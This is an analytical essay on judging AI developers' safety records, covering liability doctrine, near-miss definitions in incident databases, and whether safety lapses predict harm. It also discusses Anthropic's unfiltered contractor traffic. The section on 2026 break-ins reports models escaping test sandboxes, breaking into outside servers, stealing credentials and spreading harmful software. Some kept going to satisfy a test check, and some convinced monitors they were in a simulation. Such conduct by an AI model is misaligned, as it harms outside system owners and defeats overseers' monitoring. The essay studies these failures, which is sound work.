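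No court has decided these questions. California has combined Raine with other suits over GPT-4o in one San Francisco proceeding, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent the Raines. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The families were still waiting for an answer when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on December 1. Eight state attorneys general have also filed their own suits against OpenAI, alleging various kinds of illegal conduct, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

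### Why compliance does not settle fault

The Raines are suing for both negligence and strict product liability. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and strict liability on whether the product was defective, however careful the company was. Showing that it met a standard is usually not enough for a defendant to win on either claim.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up storm warnings in time for them to reach shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, so the owners could say they had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

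The law gives official standards more weight, but it still doesn't treat them as conclusive. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability, a summary of the law that US courts often follow, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance is evidence that the product is not defective, but a court may still find that it is. The main exception is preemption, where a federal rule displaces state law and compliance can end the case.

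A safety framework deserves much less deference than industry practice or a regulator's rules. Hand wouldn't defer to the practice of an entire industry, and a regulator at least has no product to sell. A framework is written by one company, which profits from the product and can rewrite the policy when it likes. When the framework doesn't address the harm, complying with it isn't evidence of care. Even if xAI's models refused to help with restricted chemistry, that has no bearing on whether the company took care over photographs of women. In Raine, the referrals to help are relevant to whether OpenAI took care, but its compliance with the Preparedness Framework mostly isn't.

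Evidence that a company broke its own rule is often more informative than evidence that it followed one. A company that wrote down a precaution knew about the danger and thought the precaution was feasible, and a plaintiff can use that in court. Still, courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would punish companies whose rules are stricter than the law. Proof of the rushed testing would therefore help a plaintiff, but the plaintiff would still need to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

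X restricted Grok's account within about two weeks, which suggests that the precaution would have been easy to take earlier. California's evidence rules generally don't let a jury treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage repairs, though courts are more willing to admit such evidence in strict liability cases. Someone rating companies isn't bound by this rule and can ask why a company didn't make the fix sooner.

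Both companies have pointed to their users' conduct. X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and OpenAI relies on its terms of use. Users who demanded pictures of undressed children deserve blame. But makers generally have to guard against misuse they can foresee, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers in distress and men who want to undress women will use these products. In California, a user's fault can reduce the damages without ending the claim.

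It isn't clear how well these doctrines fit chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the suits as an attempt to apply familiar law to a new kind of harm. Courts may decide that a conversation is not a product. The plaintiffs would then have to rely on negligence, where the main difficulty would be proving causation.

### Cause and exposure

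Attribution means deciding whether the system caused the harm. This is fairly easy with the Grok images, because the image is itself the harm and Grok made it. Some users would have turned to other undressing tools if Grok had refused, but those tools were harder to use and had less reach. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold in nine days.

It is much harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. OpenAI says he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, so he might have died without it. But ChatGPT could still have contributed, and a chatbot's encouragement may be more dangerous to a vulnerable person than to someone who is well. The transcripts of what ChatGPT told him can't show what he would have done if it had refused to go on. Whether a developer is more to blame because the user happened to be vulnerable is a question of what philosophers call moral luck.

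Counting deaths among users also can't show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk of suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a year even if no chatbot existed. If a chatbot raised or lowered everyone's risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths, a change too small to stand out in the total. Lawsuits also leave out the deaths a chatbot prevented, since people it talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

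After deciding which harms a product caused, a rater still has to divide them by the number of users. Suppose, hypothetically, that one company's chatbot has 800 million users and causes 80 severe cases of harm, while a smaller rival has 8 million users and causes 4. The large company has harmed twenty times as many people, but its rate is 0.1 cases per million users, compared with 0.5 for the smaller company. The smaller company's users are therefore five times as likely, on average, to be severely harmed. If the purpose is to find out which product is more dangerous, a rater who compared only the totals would mark down the wrong company.

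Small counts make rates uncertain. Four cases are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.14 to 1.3 per million, and 80 cases with a rate of about 0.08 to 0.12 per million. The ranges nearly overlap, and they would overlap if the smaller company had caused three cases instead of four.

The ranking also depends on how the rater measures exposure. If the smaller company's users spent ten times as long talking to its chatbot, the company's rate per hour of use would be half the large company's. The ranking depends on detection as well, because a company that investigates complaints and searches its logs will find more of the harm it causes.

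Grok's harm should be measured per image, not per user, because most of the people it harmed did not type the requests. The Times's estimate implies that at least two in every five pictures were sexualized images of women. That is a very high rate for any product, and xAI could reach it without crossing either of its framework's limits.

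## Near misses and hazards in AI safety records

Injury counts leave out near misses, even when they are adjusted for exposure. A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but didn't, usually because something outside the system stopped it. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Both matter when weighing breaches against harms, because breaching a procedure often creates a hazard, and luck often determines whether that hazard leads to a near miss or an injury.

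### From hazard to harm

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim draw on research into safety in older industries to divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm. A hazard becomes a hazardous situation in an environment where harm could happen. A near miss is an event in which the system could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond its control. The last stage is the harm event.

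A model that can imitate a stranger's voice is a hazard even while unused on the developer's servers, and releasing it to the public creates a hazardous situation. When a scammer uses it to impersonate a woman's son and she tries to send money, the incident is a near miss if a bank employee stops the transfer and a harm event if the money goes through.

Wei and Heim call the first two stages "issues" and the last two "incidents", and different people tend to discover each. A developer can find an issue by testing a model before anyone uses it. An incident becomes known only after the system has affected the outside world, and the person who notices may be a customer or a bank clerk who doesn't know whom to tell.

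Near misses are probably far more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harm events. These ratios depend heavily on what staff report, and nobody knows whether they carry over to AI. But if the ratio in AI is similar, a tracker that records only injuries misses most of the evidence, whether or not near misses predict accidents.

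Aviation and several other industries collect near misses systematically, sometimes through confidential schemes. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and they list the border between a near miss and a realized incident among the field's unsolved problems. Automated monitoring doesn't fill the gap, since people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in one analysis they cite of failures in generative AI cloud services.

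### Where the two trackers draw the line

The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, which it defines as alleged harms or near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide for the database's editors, dated October 2026, sets two conditions for near harm. The system must have helped create a chain of events that could easily have produced harm, and something independent of the system must have prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually does not count as such a factor.

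Two of their examples involve a robot. In one, the robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. In the other, the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, which usually doesn't count because the machine contained its own fault. Nobody is hurt in either case, but the first could have ended in injury if the worker hadn't been there and reacted in time.

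A bank employee who interrupts a voice-cloning scam is also an outside factor, so the scam counts as a near miss if a source documents how close the victim came to paying. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't qualify, since there was no chain of events to interrupt. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* cites a real entry about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only the cars' surroundings prevented a crash.

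Leaving out safeguards that work makes sense, because chatbots routinely refuse dangerous requests, and counting every refusal as a near miss would fill the database with systems working as designed. But if a developer has three safeguards and two fail before the third prevents a disaster, this is probably not a near miss under the database's test, although the developer was one failure away from catastrophe. The line between a near miss and a working safeguard is also unclear, because Atherton and McGregor allow an AI system to include human operators. If the factory had hired the worker to watch the robot, he would arguably be part of the system, and the same rescue would be a safeguard working as designed.

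Reports that involve no harm or near harm can enter the database only as issues, which cover harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category because reports that didn't qualify as incidents had piled up in the review queue. One described how small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had exploited.

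A safeguard left off is at most an issue if no harm or near miss results. Wei and Heim would call the contractor gap in Anthropic's weapons filters a hazardous situation, but the company found no conversation that nearly led to harm, so there is no incident to record. An incident would require something like a contractor obtaining dangerous instructions and being stopped by the police before he could use them. The label doesn't depend on how long the safeguard was off.

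The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve the word for events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. They define a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, and they explicitly include near misses. The scam that the bank employee stopped is therefore a hazard in the OECD's tracker and an incident in the other.

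| Event | Four-stage chain | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is off and nothing happens | Hazardous situation | Issue at most | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| The robot shuts itself down | Probably a hazardous situation | Usually not near harm | Probably a hazard |
| A worker cuts the robot's power | Near miss | Incident | Hazard |
| The robot injures the worker | Harm event | Incident | Incident |

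The OECD's hazards range from a weakness in a piece of software to a disaster that somebody averted with seconds to spare. Its monitor uses language models to classify each news event and then each article about it, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The event gets the most common label among its articles, so its category can depend on how reporters described it.

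### The break-ins of 2026

Five cases that came to light between July and September 2026 are hard to fit into these categories. In each, a company was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards against hacking reduced or absent, and the models entered real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

OpenAI's case caused the most visible damage. Its models, chiefly a research model it had never meant to release, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert on July 19; the company connected the two events on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day. Axios reported that the models ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code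 repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, though the company says its customers' data was unaffected.

On May 26, a model in training reached the internet although OpenAI had not given it access, and an internal team saw cases of this by the end of the month. On June 27, an alert led responders to models using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Almost eight weeks passed between the first unintended access and the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in.

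OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23, found three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organizations on July 27. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected.

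Casar's office had asked whether those three were the only incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed, including one of a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

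| Models | When | Who noticed | Time unnoticed | Damage to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its models | Nine days from the break-in until OpenAI made the link | 41 servers entered; credentials, some internal data and private code taken |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April or later | Anthropic's review, July 24 | Roughly three months at most | One company's credentials and user data taken, and records deleted |
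| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Anthropic's review, July 24 | Roughly three months at most | Harmful software ran on 15 systems; a security company's database entered |
| Anthropic's internal research model | June | Anthropic's review, July 24 | Several weeks | One company's application entered |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | About seven months | Outsiders' systems entered |

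The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach by July 30 had noticed nothing. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had by then conceded much of this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. With only one layer, few failures end as near misses, because no other defense is left to stop the harm.

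Anthropic later ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts. The live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they, too, accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

Several experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models seemed to have crossed a limit in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised that if a model reached the framework's Critical level, which is above High, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the research model looked "awfully like"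 it met the criteria, and Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported this.

Johnston also saw room for dispute, since the first route requires flaws "of all severity levels" and the break-in may not have involved the most severe kind. The second route seems closer to what happened, though it depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the model Critical, but it quarantined the model and delayed its most advanced training runs, which is part of what a Critical rating would have required.

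Anthropic's first three cases are weaker evidence of a dangerous new capability because the models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open. The cases are more informative about the models' judgment and the company's checks.

### Small harms that were nearly large ones

All five break-ins did some damage, so they count as incidents under both trackers' definitions. At least one was also a near miss for greater harm. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site that programmers use to install code. The site's automatic defenses removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. At that pace, 360 systems would have run it in a full day, although the pace might have dropped, since some of the early installations came from automated scanners. The site's defenses were independent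 of Anthropic and its model, so they are an outside factor in the database's sense. The event was a realized harm for the security company whose credentials the model stole and a near miss for everyone who would have installed the software later.

The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. An attacker with that much access might have been able to tamper with models that other developers download. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to their test, and most of them already had the correct one. They kept going because they had read that the test would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do. If nothing worse happened because the models weren't trying to do anything worse, no outside factor prevented the larger harm, and the case would count as a hazard under the database's criterion. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

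Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. The outcome was therefore probably lucky, although it resembles the case of the robot that shuts itself down. The database's test works best when a system's design determines its behavior and luck comes from outside. With a language model, luck can come from inside the system, because the model can behave well on one run and badly on the next.

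The damage such an event caused can be a poor guide to how serious it was. Suppose an intrusion cost its victims $1 million but had a one in a hundred chance of costing $1 billion. A company that ran the same risk again should expect to cause about $11 million in losses, eleven times the actual loss. The OECD's monitor gives each event a single label, so when an intrusion like this is labeled an incident, the label reflects the $1 million loss and not the possible $1 billion loss.

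### How people read a narrow escape

People don't always take a near miss as a warning. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors evaluated a fictional manager who had overseen the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager had skipped a peer review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw because time was short.

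Participants all read about the same decisions by Chris, but with one of three endings. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Participants rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the loss. This outcome bias favored Chris after the lucky escape, even though the flaw had caused a problem.

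In another experiment, participants were in charge of a simulated Mars rover. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and that driving through one carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure, so the overall risk of driving on was 38%. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about the rover's past.

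Some of that confidence could have been reasonable, because a run of safe crossings is some evidence that the engineers overestimated the danger. If the true risk were 40% per storm, a rover would survive three storms in a row only about 22% of the time. But both groups said they understood the risk to be 40%, so the rover's record seems to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. The mission was a simulation, and people might be more careful with a real rover.

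A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on whether they see it as a disaster that almost happened or one that didn't. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people how they would respond to dangers such as an approaching hurricane. People who had heard that earlier storms passed without damage were less inclined to protect themselves. People who had also heard how bad things could have been, for example that a tree had fallen on a neighbor's car, were more inclined to take precautions.

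OpenAI's staff may have read the early signs in the first way. When the alert came on June 27, no outsider was known to have been harmed, and the test continued. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and began closing the gaps it knew about, and then the tests resumed. By July 8 the models had rebuilt their message board. But OpenAI says that the people leading the July response didn't know about the message board or its significance. If so, they missed part of the warning rather than misreading it. Hindsight can also make us judge the staff unfairly, because it makes one ignored alert stand out from all the others.

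A public tracker probably wouldn't have recorded those signs even if OpenAI had published them immediately. They occurred during a test and had no identifiable victim, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume against including model errors that stay inside testing. The rule keeps the database from filling with failed benchmarks, but it would also have excluded the best warning of the Hugging Face break-in.

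In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since the models had arguably had good reason to think that everything they met was simulated. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In reruns, making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The July explanation was more reassuring because closing the connection and correcting the instructions would fix most of the problem if the models had simply been misinformed. But models that tend to explain away signs that they are doing damage could do so again wherever the evidence is ambiguous.

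## Whether procedural lapses predict later harm

In its second explanation of its break-ins, Anthropic took one failure as a sign of others to come. Likewise, people who mark a developer down for a harmless breach usually expect a company that skips tests or forgets a filter to hurt somebody eventually.

A breach could predict later harm in two ways. It may remove a protection, making harm more likely until the protection is back. Or it may reveal a wider problem at the company, such as sloppy record-keeping or a habit of putting launches first, that will cause trouble elsewhere. Switching a filter back on restores the protection but doesn't fix the wider problem.

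### Leading and lagging indicators

At a refinery, the number of deaths is a lagging indicator, and the number of pressure-relief valves overdue for testing is a leading one. Leading indicators are attractive because disasters are rare. A plant might explode only once in fifty years but have overdue valves to count every month.

A measure is a leading indicator of harm only if it predicts later harm. Valves overdue for maintenance predict explosions only if plants with more of them explode more often, and someone has to check whether they do. Whether a measure is leading or lagging also depends on the event. A valve sticking during a test is a lagging indicator of poor maintenance and a leading indicator of an explosion. Past harm can predict future harm too, as car insurers assume when they raise a driver's premium after a crash.

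### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this famous ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the tip, and many concluded that preventing the small accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

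In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele reported that nobody could produce Heinrich's original records, and that Heinrich had changed his description of the 330 accidents between editions, later describing them as accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. Heinrich's ratio cannot hold for some kinds of accident, since it would give a roofer who falls ten floors a 10-in-11 chance of escaping injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, studied about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies and found a different ratio, with 600 near misses and 30 cases of property damage for every 10 minor injuries and 1 serious one.

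Manuele's more damaging evidence was that between 1999 and 2003, American workers' compensation claims worth less than $2,000 became 34% less frequent, while those worth more than $50,000 became only 7% less frequent. If the ratio of minor to serious accidents were fixed, both would have fallen by the same percentage. Companies had apparently improved much more at preventing cheap accidents than expensive ones.

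A weaker version of Heinrich's idea has held up better. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death. Linda Bellamy (2015), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Major Hazard, Fatal and Non-Fatal Accidents*, analyzed about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents and found that the ratio of minor to fatal accidents varied greatly with the type of hazard. Her results suggest that small accidents help predict large ones mainly when both come from the same hazard. For AI, a count of rude chatbot replies probably doesn't help predict weapons misuse, but a count of successful attempts to get around a weapons filter might.

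### Texas City and Challenger

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. In 2004, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, although three workers died there that year.

BP commissioned a panel under the former secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its processes were safe. Personal injuries are mostly slips, falls and cuts. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the equipment. Gloves and handrail training can reduce personal injuries without making a refinery's towers less likely to overflow.

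The refinery's procedural lapses were much better evidence. The federal Chemical Safety Board found that the stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, that operators had let the liquid rise too high in most recent startups, and that managers had allowed the restart although workers had reported faulty instruments. Anyone tracking these problems would have worried about this tower in particular.

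Such lapses are easy to find after an explosion, though. The Baker panel reported seeing people tolerate serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, and only one had a major explosion. A forecaster who had predicted a disaster at each would have been right once and wrong four times, at least over those years. That might still be a very good forecast, because most refineries don't have a disaster of this size in any given decade.

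Before NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, it had a different kind of warning, which was damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers inspecting recovered boosters had found that hot gas was damaging the seals, which it was never supposed to reach. Because the seals had always held, NASA came to treat some damage as acceptable. In 1985, after an especially bad case, it imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for flight after flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their rules, so a count of breaches might have missed the problem.

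Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger because cold weather was forecast. The discussion that night concentrated on earlier flights with damaged joints, which had launched in both cool and warm weather, so the link between cold and damage looked weak. It is much clearer when the flights without damage are included. Among the 23 earlier launches with data, all four with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the other 19. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to those 23 launches and estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at Challenger's 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

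So the precursors did predict the disaster, but only when considered together with the uneventful flights. Lists of AI companies' lapses usually leave out the comparable cases, in which a company followed its procedure.

### Putting a probability on a lapse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone furthest in using lapses to predict harm. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. No serious damage followed, because the reactor was at low power and they noticed the valve within about twenty minutes. Eighteen months later, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the warning from Davis-Besse had never reached the operators. That reactor, built by the same manufacturer, was running near full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about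 half the core melted.

The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979. Analysts take an event such as a failed pump or a fire and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that, given the event, further failures would damage the core. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which a worker started by using a candle to look for air leaks, the calculated probability was about 20%.

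If something was broken for a while without setting off an accident, the analysts work out how much the fault raised the risk and multiply by its duration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant normally has a yearly core damage risk of 2 in 100,000, and that this rises to 20 in 100,000 while a backup pump is out of service. Thirty days without the pump add

(0.00020 − 0.00002) × 30/365 ≈ 0.000015,

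or about 15 in a million, which makes the broken pump a precursor even if nobody ever needed it. This is the earlier *r* × *t*, with an actual estimate of *r*.

Davis-Besse had trouble again in 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. The plant's official performance indicators, which were meant to give early warning, had shown no sign of the problem.

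It's hard to tell how good the program's forecasts are. The program covers events from 1969 on, and in that time only Three Mile Island has damaged the core of an American commercial reactor. One accident is too few to show whether events rated at one in a thousand lead to disaster that often. The method does separate the seriousness of a lapse from its outcome. Regulators also rate events on a severity scale and issue fines, but those are separate from this method. No AI developer has published a comparable model of its safeguards. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low", it gives no number.

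### Mines, airlines and trucks

Mining is a good industry for testing whether violations predict accidents, because federal inspectors visit every underground coal mine in the United States at least once a quarter. They record violations even if nobody has been hurt or the company doesn't want to discuss them.

At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, violations seem to have clearly predicted harm. In 2009 inspectors issued the mine 515 citations and orders, and it received orders for the most serious kind of negligence at nearly 19 times the national rate. In April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners. A computer error had kept the mine off a list for tougher enforcement.

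The statistical evidence is less striking. *Data Mining Mining Data* (2004), by the economists Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth, examined whether federal enforcement reduced injuries in underground coal mines. They ran more than 200 versions of their model and deliberately picked the one that made the regulator look best, and the safety gains were still too small to justify the cost. If violations were a major cause of injuries, pressing mines to fix them should have helped more. Violations could still be a useful sign, because a mine with hundreds of citations may have managers who neglect many things, including things that no inspector can cite.

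A breach can predict harm without causing it. Guohua Li and colleagues (2005), in *Driving While Intoxicated History as a Risk Marker for General Aviation Pilots*, followed 335,672 private and other noncommercial pilots and found that those with a record of drunk driving were 43% more likely to crash a plane, after adjusting for age, sex and flying experience. Drunk driving doesn't damage a plane, but a record of it is evidence about the pilot.

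Evidence from whole airlines gives less support to using minor events as a forecast. In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared American jet carriers' records of nonfatal accidents and incidents with their passengers' risk of death. The nonfatal events did not predict that risk, and if anything, carriers with more of them had a lower risk of death. This may be partly noise, because fatal crashes are so rare that a few of them determine an airline's record, but airlines that report more diligently may also be safer.

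Companies can also weaken the link between lapses and later harm by learning from their lapses. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, with Dillon and Tinsley, studied accidents and near misses at American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines had fewer accidents after they or other airlines had an accident, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger. So the same event can be followed by more harm or less, depending on whether the company takes it seriously.

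Truck inspections give the most direct test of whether breaking individual rules predicts harm. In *Modifying the Compliance, Safety, Accountability Program Would Improve the Ability to Identify High Risk Carriers*, the US Government Accountability Office (2014) examined the federal system that scores trucking companies on their violations. Even with hundreds of thousands of companies and several million roadside inspections a year, most rules were broken too rarely for anyone to establish a strong link to crashes. The system also labeled many companies high-risk that then had no crash.

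These studies moderately support the claim that lapses predict later harm. The link is strongest when the lapse and the harm involve the same hazard and an independent inspector records the lapses. It is weakest, and may even reverse, when the record depends on what companies choose to report.

### Anthropic's missing filters

The gap in Anthropic's screening of contractor conversations is probably the best-documented harmless breach by an AI developer, and it shows how much a company can learn from one. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate or converse with Claude to produce training data.

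Midway through this period, in February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". The protections it cited included the classifiers and the manual vetting of users exempt from them. At the time, a configuration error exempted roughly 50,000 contractors, none of whom Anthropic had vetted. Outside vendors had hired them, and according to The Next Web, many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in total, and nearly all of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

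The cause was a setting that marked traffic as internal and turned off both blocking and logging, leaving only the raw transcripts.

Anthropic disclosed all this on August 14, 2026, in the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). It had used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, marked 1,197 of them as high risk, and then sorted those.

| Group | Transcripts | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
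| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | No reading reported |
| Contractors hired to attack the model on purpose (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. The company reasons that meaningful help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) counters that a would-be attacker may be stuck on one step, in which case a single conversation could be enough.

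Staff searched least thoroughly among the red-teamers, where Anthropic itself thought an attacker could hide. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had a good excuse for asking how to make a pathogen, but staff read only 30 transcripts from this group. If they drew the 30 from the 378 that the model had flagged, finding nothing wrong is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as about 34 bad ones among the 378. There is no sign that any were bad, and nearly all such requests presumably came from honest red-teamers.

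Anthropic also corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It wrote that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk at all. It also came to think it more likely that it had other undiscovered gaps of the same kind. Mowshowitz thought it was right to worry about these possible gaps more than the known one, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and apply to many people.

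A second failure on the same platforms gave some evidence for the wider worry. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model directly. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. This failure had a separate cause, so two safeguards had failed on one part of the company's systems, and Anthropic's own monitoring seems to have caught neither promptly.

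In the same document, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against its wishes. It moved the rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which had caused real damage. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior people disagreed over whether to change the rating. It revised the other forecast in the document because of a breach that had hurt nobody.

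### What finding no harm proves

Anthropic's search found no contractor among 50,000 people who had tried to get help with a weapon. Even if the search would have caught every such contractor, this result excludes, by the rule introduced earlier and with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 50,000, or about one person in 17,000.

The relevant number is the 50,000 people who had the chance to do harm. A rate of 3 in 133 million exchanges looks much more reassuring, but exchanges aren't independent of each other. The average contractor produced about 2,660, and someone who isn't interested in weapons won't be interested in them in any of those exchanges.

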